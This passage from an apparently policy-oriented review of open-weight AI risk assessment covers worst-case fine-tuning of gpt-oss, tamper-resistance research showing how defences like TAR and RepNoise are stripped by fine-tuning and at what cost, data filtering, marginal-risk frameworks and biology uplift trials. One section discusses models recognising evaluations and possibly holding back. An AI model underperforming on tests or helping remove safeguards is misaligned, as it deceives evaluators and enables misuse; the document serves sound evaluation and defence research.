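METR pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the classification of gpt-oss seemed to depend heavily on one skill. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". It later mentioned internal thresholds set in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

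The study also reports only what one team achieved at one level of effort. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that someone who put the filtered biology texts back into the training data might get further. METR noted that the review did not cover attackers with more resources, or a biology company that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result. The assumption that attackers could not train such a model from scratch depends more on their lack of skill than on the cost. According to OpenAI, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour.

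The study may have been too pessimistic about a novice working alone in 2025, since few criminals have OpenAI's training system or staff. This matters less for a state, or for a novice who can download a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned.

The comparison with other open-weight models had a different bias, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and tested the others as released. They therefore probably underestimated the other models and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

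### How the conclusion reads in late 2026

The claim that gpt-oss barely advanced the open-weight frontier is easier to defend now than in August 2025, because much stronger open-weight models are available. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on short security tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the fixes.

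Comparison with a closed model has held up less well as a method. Being weaker than o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both domains. But o3 was not the closed frontier in biology even in August 2025, when OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in that domain. In 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for a model called Astra, meaning that the model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A developer today could truthfully say that its open-weight model is behind the closed frontier, even though the model might be far more dangerous than o3.

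Wallace and colleagues foresaw part of this. They warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open-weight models to High. They also thought that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at the same pace.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger a model's refusals hide. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. To estimate those capabilities, they multiply two numbers:

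E = A × C

A is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and C is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers rather than refuses. A model scores zero if it refuses all of these requests or knows nothing about the subjects, even if it does perfectly on the other measure.

The study removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but the versions without safeguards answered up to 95%.

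Suppose that fine-tuning raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest Llama. The small model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.50, and the large model's from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. The gap widens with size because larger models can answer more questions correctly but refuse nearly all of them before fine-tuning. The comparison may understate this growth, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. After correcting for guessing, the small model's accuracy is about 40% and the large model's about 80%.

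The most useful finding for release decisions is that the original models' scores barely changed with size. Someone who tested only the shipped models would have rated a 1-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion-parameter one about equally safe. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied much more often than the rest even before tampering.

The estimate is rough because it measures accuracy only on harmless questions and compliance on dangerous ones, then assumes the model would be as accurate on the dangerous ones. Two model families are also too few to establish a general rule. Both relied on ordinary refusal training, so the gap might be smaller for models built to resist tampering. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers did not try to teach the models anything new, so their figures do not cover ability that an attacker adds.

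Even when developers remove hazardous training data, tests of the released model do not reliably show how dangerous it could become after fine-tuning. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes experiments on specialised biology models in which harmful knowledge persisted after filtering and could be recovered with common techniques.

### How few developers test this way

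In July 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what the leading developers had published. Meta reported assessing its Llama models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 contained a short check on subjects such as fraud and pornography, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. As far as the researchers could tell, none of these developers had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

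OpenAI's study appeared a month later, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 for the research organisation RAND. Only one family met all four of their criteria for evaluating such models, and most met none. Some of the 37 may be too weak to justify an expensive study, but that does not explain why so few tests have been reported for the strongest.

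No developer appears to have published a comparable study since OpenAI's. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro after they were public and made no special effort to bring out their full ability, so it thinks its results are probably slight underestimates. Refusals barely affected the tests, since repeating a refused task a few times was enough to get the model to do it.

In November 2026 Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that warning levels in pre-release tests should be stricter for open-weight models, because the developer can't add controls later. It also notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for such models. *Beyond the Binary* had likewise found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release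 an open-weight model.

Without a shared standard, a developer gains little from testing thoroughly. An alarming result could delay the release, while a rival that ran only the standard refusal tests would have no such result to explain. Casper and colleagues add that developers have an incentive to use superficial safeguards, which do well in ordinary tests but fail as soon as someone tampers with the model.

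### Why scores age

A dangerous-capability test can reassure people only while models fail it. Once most models pass, testers call it saturated, because it no longer separates dangerous models from merely competent ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at these challenges.

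Better tools and more computing power at the time of use can also raise the score of an unchanged model. OpenAI reported that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the larger gpt-oss model scored 5.2% at low reasoning effort without tools, 14.9% at high effort without tools, and 19.0% at high effort with tools. Some kinds of extra effort do not help. Wallace and colleagues found no gain in biology from letting many copies of the model vote on an answer. But better agent software might partly correct the clumsiness that held gpt-oss back in the security tests, and an attacker in 2026 can combine weights from 2025 with any software written since.

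Questions from published tests can also end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Training on the public questions could explain the difference, but so could private tests that cover harder skills. In a danger test, leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is a less serious error for a release decision than a score that is too low.

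A model that recognises a test and holds back would produce that error. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The experiment measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they would deliberately fail it.

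Worst-case fine-tuning gives some protection against a model holding back in tests, because rewarding correct answers during training also trains it out of holding back. This works where testers know the right answer, as in an exam or a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. It works less well for open-ended planning, where testers may not notice that the model could have done better.

### How quickly models used up the UK's cyber ranges

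The UK institute has built a series of increasingly difficult cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had averaged 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so its score partly reflected that limit.

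AISI concluded that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and began to build harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. The network took five months to build, according to a Russian news report, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

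The result is a limited guide to real attacks because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Some harder challenges also remain unsolved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the top category, "Elite".

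Forecasts of progress have also become outdated quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projections.

The older range is still informative for open-weight models. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, so a test that has become too easy for the closed models can still measure the open ones for a while.

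### Worst-case fine-tuning on the five criteria

| Criterion | Testing the model as shipped | Testing after worst-case fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Poor: refusals hide ability | Fair: tests the right subject, but not the later steps to harm |
| Robust | Poor: tampering can overturn the result | Fair: depends on the testers' effort and choice of tests |
| Durable | Poor | Poor for low scores, better for high ones |
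| Measurable for a model nobody hosts | Good | Good, for those with the skill and money |
| Available before release | Good | Good, if the developer does it or gives others access |

The main advantage of worst-case fine-tuning over compute and perplexity is validity, because it would distinguish a model that knows virology from one that doesn't. Its robustness depends on details that developers could publish but mostly don't, such as how much they spent, which methods failed and what score would have changed their decision. Small tests also add noise. A model with a true success rate of 50% can easily score 14 points too high or too low on 52 questions, and some of these comparisons rely on much smaller differences.

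If testers show that a model can do something dangerous, that remains true of the weights for as long as copies exist, although better defences may make the ability less harmful. A failure to show this holds only for the methods and tools available at the time. Testers therefore need to report a low score with its date and the effort they made, and somebody has to repeat the test as methods improve. If a repeat test after an open release shows that the model is more dangerous than first measured, testers can only warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

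## Measuring how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards

Worst-case fine-tuning shows how dangerous a model can become once somebody has removed its safeguards. Other researchers measure how much work it takes to remove them. If it takes enough work, many people who might misuse the model will give up, and a developer could release a fairly capable model with less worry.

### Tamper resistance and its units

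Tamper resistance is the smallest amount of effort that makes a safeguard fail:

R = min c(a), over all attacks a that succeed

Here c(a) measures the resources that attack a requires. Researchers usually count these in training steps (single updates of the model's weights) or in the examples or tokens that the attacker trains on. Some convert them into hours of computing or dollars.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as failure. A refusal safeguard has failed when the model answers most of the dangerous requests it is given. If the safeguard was meant to keep knowledge of a subject out of the model, the usual test is whether the attacked model does as well on that subject as an otherwise identical model that never had the safeguard. Many studies also require the attack to leave the model's general abilities mostly intact, since a model that can no longer write coherent sentences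 is of little use to an attacker.

Testers can report only the fewest steps that any attack they tried needed to remove the safeguards. A published resistance of 5,000 steps can therefore fall as other people try more attacks, but it can't rise.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between models. In an invented example, model A has 7 billion parameters, and its safeguard fails after 2,000 steps, each on 16 examples of 500 tokens. Model B has 70 billion parameters, and its safeguard fails after 500 steps, each on 64 examples of 2,000 tokens. A takes four times as many steps as B, but by the 6 × N × D rule it takes far fewer operations, 6.7 × 10^17 compared with 2.7 × 10^19. A chip that rents for $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed performs 10^18 operations for roughly $3.30, so removing the safeguard costs about $2.20 for A and $89 for B.

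| Unit | Model A | Model B | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000 | 500 | A, by 4 times |
| Examples | 32,000 | 32,000 | Equal |
| Tokens | 16 million | 64 million | B, by 4 times |
| Cost of computing | $2 | $90 | B, by 40 times |

A developer could truthfully advertise either model as safer. Casper and colleagues consider this mixture of units an unsolved problem in testing for tampering.

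### What happened when other teams tested the defences

A few dozen steps of fine-tuning can undo ordinary refusal training. In 2024 two groups published defences meant to last much longer. A model protected by the first, RepNoise, still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The second, TAR, was designed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model permanently. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps and was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks its inventors had considered.

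Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests on both protected models. At first they used the inventors' own code, changing it only to shuffle the attacker's training data, and ran each attack five times. The unmodified code had fed the data to the model in the same order every time, so each attack always gave the same result.

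TAR was meant to keep a model's accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology near 25%, the score expected from guessing. In the original tests, two of the three attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated had failed completely, and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. After shuffling, the best of five runs for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the same model without TAR. RepNoise also failed against the best runs at two of the three training settings.

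Other small changes had similar effects. A widely used training program broke the defences more reliably than the inventors' own code did, and slightly changing the settings made an unreliable attack on TAR work consistently. An early version of TAR scored above 45% without any attack when Qi and colleagues put the same questions to it in chat format. A later version fixed this, but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Training on harmless text also brought back much of the information the two defences were supposed to have removed, so the models had probably still contained it.

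The TAR paper had reported an average over 28 attacks, most of them variations on one approach. An attacker can try all 28 and keep whichever works, so the defense's worst result matters much more than its average. Qi and colleagues wanted developers to make narrower claims, like the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so the manufacturer doesn't have to claim that nobody can open it.

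Many other defences have also proved weaker than first reported. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands of examples or more, but even the best have lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. This can happen without dishonesty, because inventors have little reason to keep attacking a defence that has just survived their tests.

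*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) limited the attacker's effort and measured how harmful the model became. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 combinations of settings for each. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%.

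Counting training steps can also miss the easiest attack, which may not require any. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested protected models with well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. The attacks' success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case.

The formula for combining results also affects which model ranks first. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiplied a model's safety, meaning the share of hazardous biology questions it got wrong, by its accuracy on general tests. They calculated this product every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combined the results into one score. Among 11 models, the one protected by TAR came last, and Microsoft's small Phi-3, which had none of the three tamper defences in the study, came first. The TAR model's safety score was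 high, at 0.917, but its general accuracy was 0.144, worse than guessing on four-option questions. The formula also favours models that never knew much biology, because they get high safety scores without any safeguard.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents fundamental theoretical limits that may also narrow the range of defences likely to work, and points researchers towards cryptographic methods and changes in how models are built.

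### Filtering hazardous material out of the training data

Defences like TAR start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead remove hazardous documents before training begins, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject. This approach has produced the best evidence so far for a lasting safeguard.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list taken from papers on hazardous biology. A small language model could then review the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through. This review used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the review and discarded every flagged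 document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

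They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted substantially, more than ten times as much as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid the defences added after training, but it did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge. That contrast is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. But all of these models were weak by current standards, and the researchers had trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half the questions on the public biology test.

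A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. A defence applied after training prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They pointed out that someone who can find the right document can read it themselves, so the model may add little.

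This reply is convincing for a fact stated in one abstract, but less so for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where the hard part is knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subjects better than outsiders, and that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether the same is true of large models.

Casper and colleagues report a less encouraging result from OpenAI, where Wallace and colleagues found in their worst-case study of gpt-oss that the model's data filtering was ineffective. The two results are hard to reconcile because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it. Casper and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests that filtering works when it covers a whole field of science, but works poorly for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Whether it can help with computer security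 is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Results from 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For removing whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These fractions measure how poorly the model handles medicine before fine-tuning, not how hard it is to add medical knowledge by fine-tuning. Under adversarial fine-tuning, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

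Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. With filtering alone, a model of about 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. With the added suppression it needed 2.09 million, or 20 times as many. Although the relative increase is large, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the number used in pretraining, and training on them would cost about four cents at the price used above. A full recovery would cost more, because the suppressed model remained worse than the filtered one at medical questions even after longer fine-tuning.

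In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. They also estimated the cost of the Deep Ignorance attack at about $50 for a single run and less than $100 to reverse the filter.

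The computation needed seems to grow with the size of the model. Maiwald and colleagues needed at most 0.44 × 10^18 operations to restore a model with 150 million parameters, about ten times that for one with 650 million, and 14 to 24 × 10^18 for the largest. If the computation kept rising in proportion to size, which nobody has tested, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their largest would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. That might deter a hobbyist, but the attacker OpenAI assumed in its study of gpt-oss, who has more than a million dollars, could easily afford it.

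### What the number says about risk

Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet build enough resistance into a model to create a meaningful barrier. They estimate that thousands of steps may take a computer only minutes and cost tens of dollars. None of these experiments comes close to showing a safeguard that is extremely difficult to remove, which an exemption would require under SIIA's reading of the executive order.

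Redistribution makes the figure even less meaningful. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If removal costs $10,000 and 10,000 people download the stripped copy, the cost is $1 per download, and the downloaders pay none of it. This problem doesn't arise with safes, because a burglar has to spend 15 minutes on every TL-15 safe. The cost of removal should therefore be compared with the budget of the most capable person willing to share the result.

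People already share thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, according to a count by Casper and colleagues. Most of these changes probably target refusals, which annoy many users who intend no harm. Far fewer people have a reason to restore a model's missing knowledge of pathogens, and a group planning an attack would be unlikely to share its work. Sharing modified models may therefore weaken filtering less than it weakens refusals, unless a biology company retrains a model for its own research and publishes it.

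The best argument for taking tamper resistance seriously is that computing power may be the easiest requirement for an attacker to meet. Maiwald and colleagues note that their estimate for the Deep Ignorance attack assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset. A novice may be unable to build one, because that requires finding hazardous texts, judging which are correct and preparing them for training. Maiwald and colleagues also note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial hardware and expertise to fine-tune or even to run.

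How much protection this gives depends on the subject. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so data would be a weak barrier unless governments or database operators restricted access. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for such restrictions, because their models became good at predicting the proteins of a particular family of viruses only when trained on data from that family. The barrier could be much higher for unpublished laboratory know-how. But none of these experiments measured the cost of collecting the data, and the researchers who ran the attacks were experts in machine learning. A more useful figure would be the total cost to a specified kind of attacker, including data, labour and failed attempts.

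### Tamper resistance on the five criteria

| Criterion | Safeguards added after training | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Poor: removal is cheap, and one person can do it for everyone | Fair if the cost includes data and skill, poor if it counts only steps |
| Robust | Poor: random order, settings or question format can reverse the result | Fair: better results under attack, but few independent tests |
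| Durable | Poor: new attacks can only lower the figure | Unknown for large models; computing gets cheaper and supplied information gets around it |
| Measurable for a model nobody hosts | Good | Fair: outsiders usually lack an unfiltered twin for comparison |
| Available before release | Good | Good, but a bad result may mean training again from scratch |

O'Brien, Glarou, Maiwald and their colleagues knew what full recovery would look like because they had also trained a version of the model on unfiltered data. A company is unlikely to pay for a second frontier model just to provide that comparison. Outsiders could instead set a fixed score as the target, such as the average of human experts on a virology test, and report what it costs to reach it. This would measure how cheaply somebody can make the model dangerous, which is more relevant to a release decision than how well one particular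 safeguard holds.

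## Marginal risk and the trials that try to measure it

A model that anyone can cheaply make dangerous still adds little risk if attackers already have equally good help. This added risk, called marginal risk, was the basis for NTIA's 2024 conclusion, and some developers now cite it when they publish weights. Marginal risk depends as much on what the model is compared with as on the model itself, whereas compute, test scores and tamper resistance describe only the model.

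### A framework in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security into six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive email for a particular victim, illustrates each step.

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone fraudster and an intelligence service would go about it differently.
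2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters wrote such emails long before language models existed.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems already filter suspicious messages.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. If the filters catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, the model has added little.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against any new risk, for instance by using the same models to build better filters.
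6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

People who skip steps in assessing marginal risk can draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. One researcher might show that an open model describes dangerous pathogens accurately, and another might reply that the same information is on the web. Both may be right, but neither has shown whether the model makes an attack more likely.

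Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for two kinds of misuse and reached very different results.

| Step | Automated discovery of software flaws | Digitally altered intimate images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states search software for weaknesses | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already produce such images |
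| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders who run the same tools first | Platforms take images down, but the software is widespread and runs on home computers |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model | Users fine-tune models to depict a specific person, non-experts can then use them, and real victims exist |
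| Ease of defence | Models also help defenders find and fix flaws | Nobody can recall the models, though websites can remove versions made for this purpose |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones are safer |
| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Keeping a model's weights private also gives much less protection against attackers searching code for flaws than against users making sexual images of real people. The provider of a closed image generator can block requests for such images, while users of an open one can easily get around the block. But programmers routinely search code for flaws, so the provider of a closed model would struggle to tell an attacker from a customer.

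The low 2024 rating for software flaws is out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved. When GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into exploits, defenders had already found the flaws, but attackers could still have used them. This doesn't show that criminals have done so. Kapoor and colleagues warned against treating all cyber threats as one, and turning a known fix into an exploit is a different task from finding an unknown flaw. Exploit writing therefore needs an assessment separate from the 2024 rating.

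### What the 2024 literature review found

Kapoor and colleagues also checked one published study in each of seven areas against their six steps. The areas were spear phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Every study except the one on child sexual abuse material left the analysis incomplete, so those six were not enough to show that open models had increased the risk.

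Supporters of open release have good reason to cite this result, but it is a judgement on seven studies, and the risks may be larger or smaller than those studies showed. The study of intimate images was among the six incomplete ones, yet Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in that area in their own analysis. They also said that the framework could not settle a release decision by itself, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

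The evidence has grown most in biology, where there were two small trials to cite in early 2024. More than 700 people have since taken part in larger ones.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial turns the fourth step into an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, give everyone the same task, and have assessors score the results without knowing who used the model. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, the uplift is either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the risk ratio, p₁ / p₀.

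The absolute difference and the ratio can leave very different impressions. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% is only two percentage points, but it triples the number of successes. For rare and severe harms, the ratio is usually more informative because the expected number of successful attacks rises in the same proportion.

Properly measuring the marginal risk of an open release would take three groups. One would have only the internet, the second would have closed models as providers offer them, and the third would have the open-weight model with its refusals removed. Comparing the open-weight group with the internet group would show what AI adds, and comparing it with the closed-model group would show what the release adds. None of the trials described below had all three groups.

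### The early trials

RAND ran one of the first trials, using models from the summer of 2023. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 15 teams and that the viability of their plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time.

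OpenAI published its own trial in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Kapoor and colleagues cited both trials as finding that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. Both results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are three years old and the trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

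### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic trial so far, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges.

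Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy. Participants received no instructions and had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

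The models did seem to help people get further. The group that had them was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. It also succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and did so about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

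Most people in both groups did badly at assembling DNA, a task on which the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that novices may not have known what to ask or how to spot a bad answer.

### Novices at a computer

Work at a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who used the internet had scores on four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used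 them.

This study had looser controls than the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 people who did programming tasks, while the other ten alternated between working with and without models. Everybody knew which condition they were in, and the available models changed during the study. These weaknesses could have inflated the estimate, but they probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

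Both trials used models from mid-2025, so their results probably differ because of the tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring several abilities separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from mistakes.

A model can raise the risk without being useful at the laboratory bench, so a null result in the laboratory is only partly reassuring. In the invented outbreak example, a model that helped only with planning quadrupled the expected number of successes. However, nobody has shown that a fourfold gain on biology questions means four times as many workable plans, and people who get a plan only because of a model may be worse than others at carrying it out.

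### Trials of attack planning

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested planning directly. Their 527 participants knew a little of the relevant science and played an attacker with a limited budget. Some wrote their plans with a web search engine and others with an unnamed model awaiting release. One group wrote a plan without the model and then used it to improve the plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved the model.

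The researchers decided in advance that a gain would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. They reported material uplift for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. In biology, the experts judged that 19% of the model-assisted plans contained instruction of expert quality or better, but the plans as a whole were not materially better than those written with a search engine, which a test of the model's answers alone would not have shown.

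Amazon then trained the model to resist the kinds of requests that had produced the radiological uplift and updated its content filter. In a repeat trial, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but neither measure would remain effective after an open release.

Only one of these trials is known to have used open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a five-hour exercise held before the American company released Beam, its first open-weight model. Twenty people without a scientific education had to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already reconstructed and described in published papers. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, with no other source of information.

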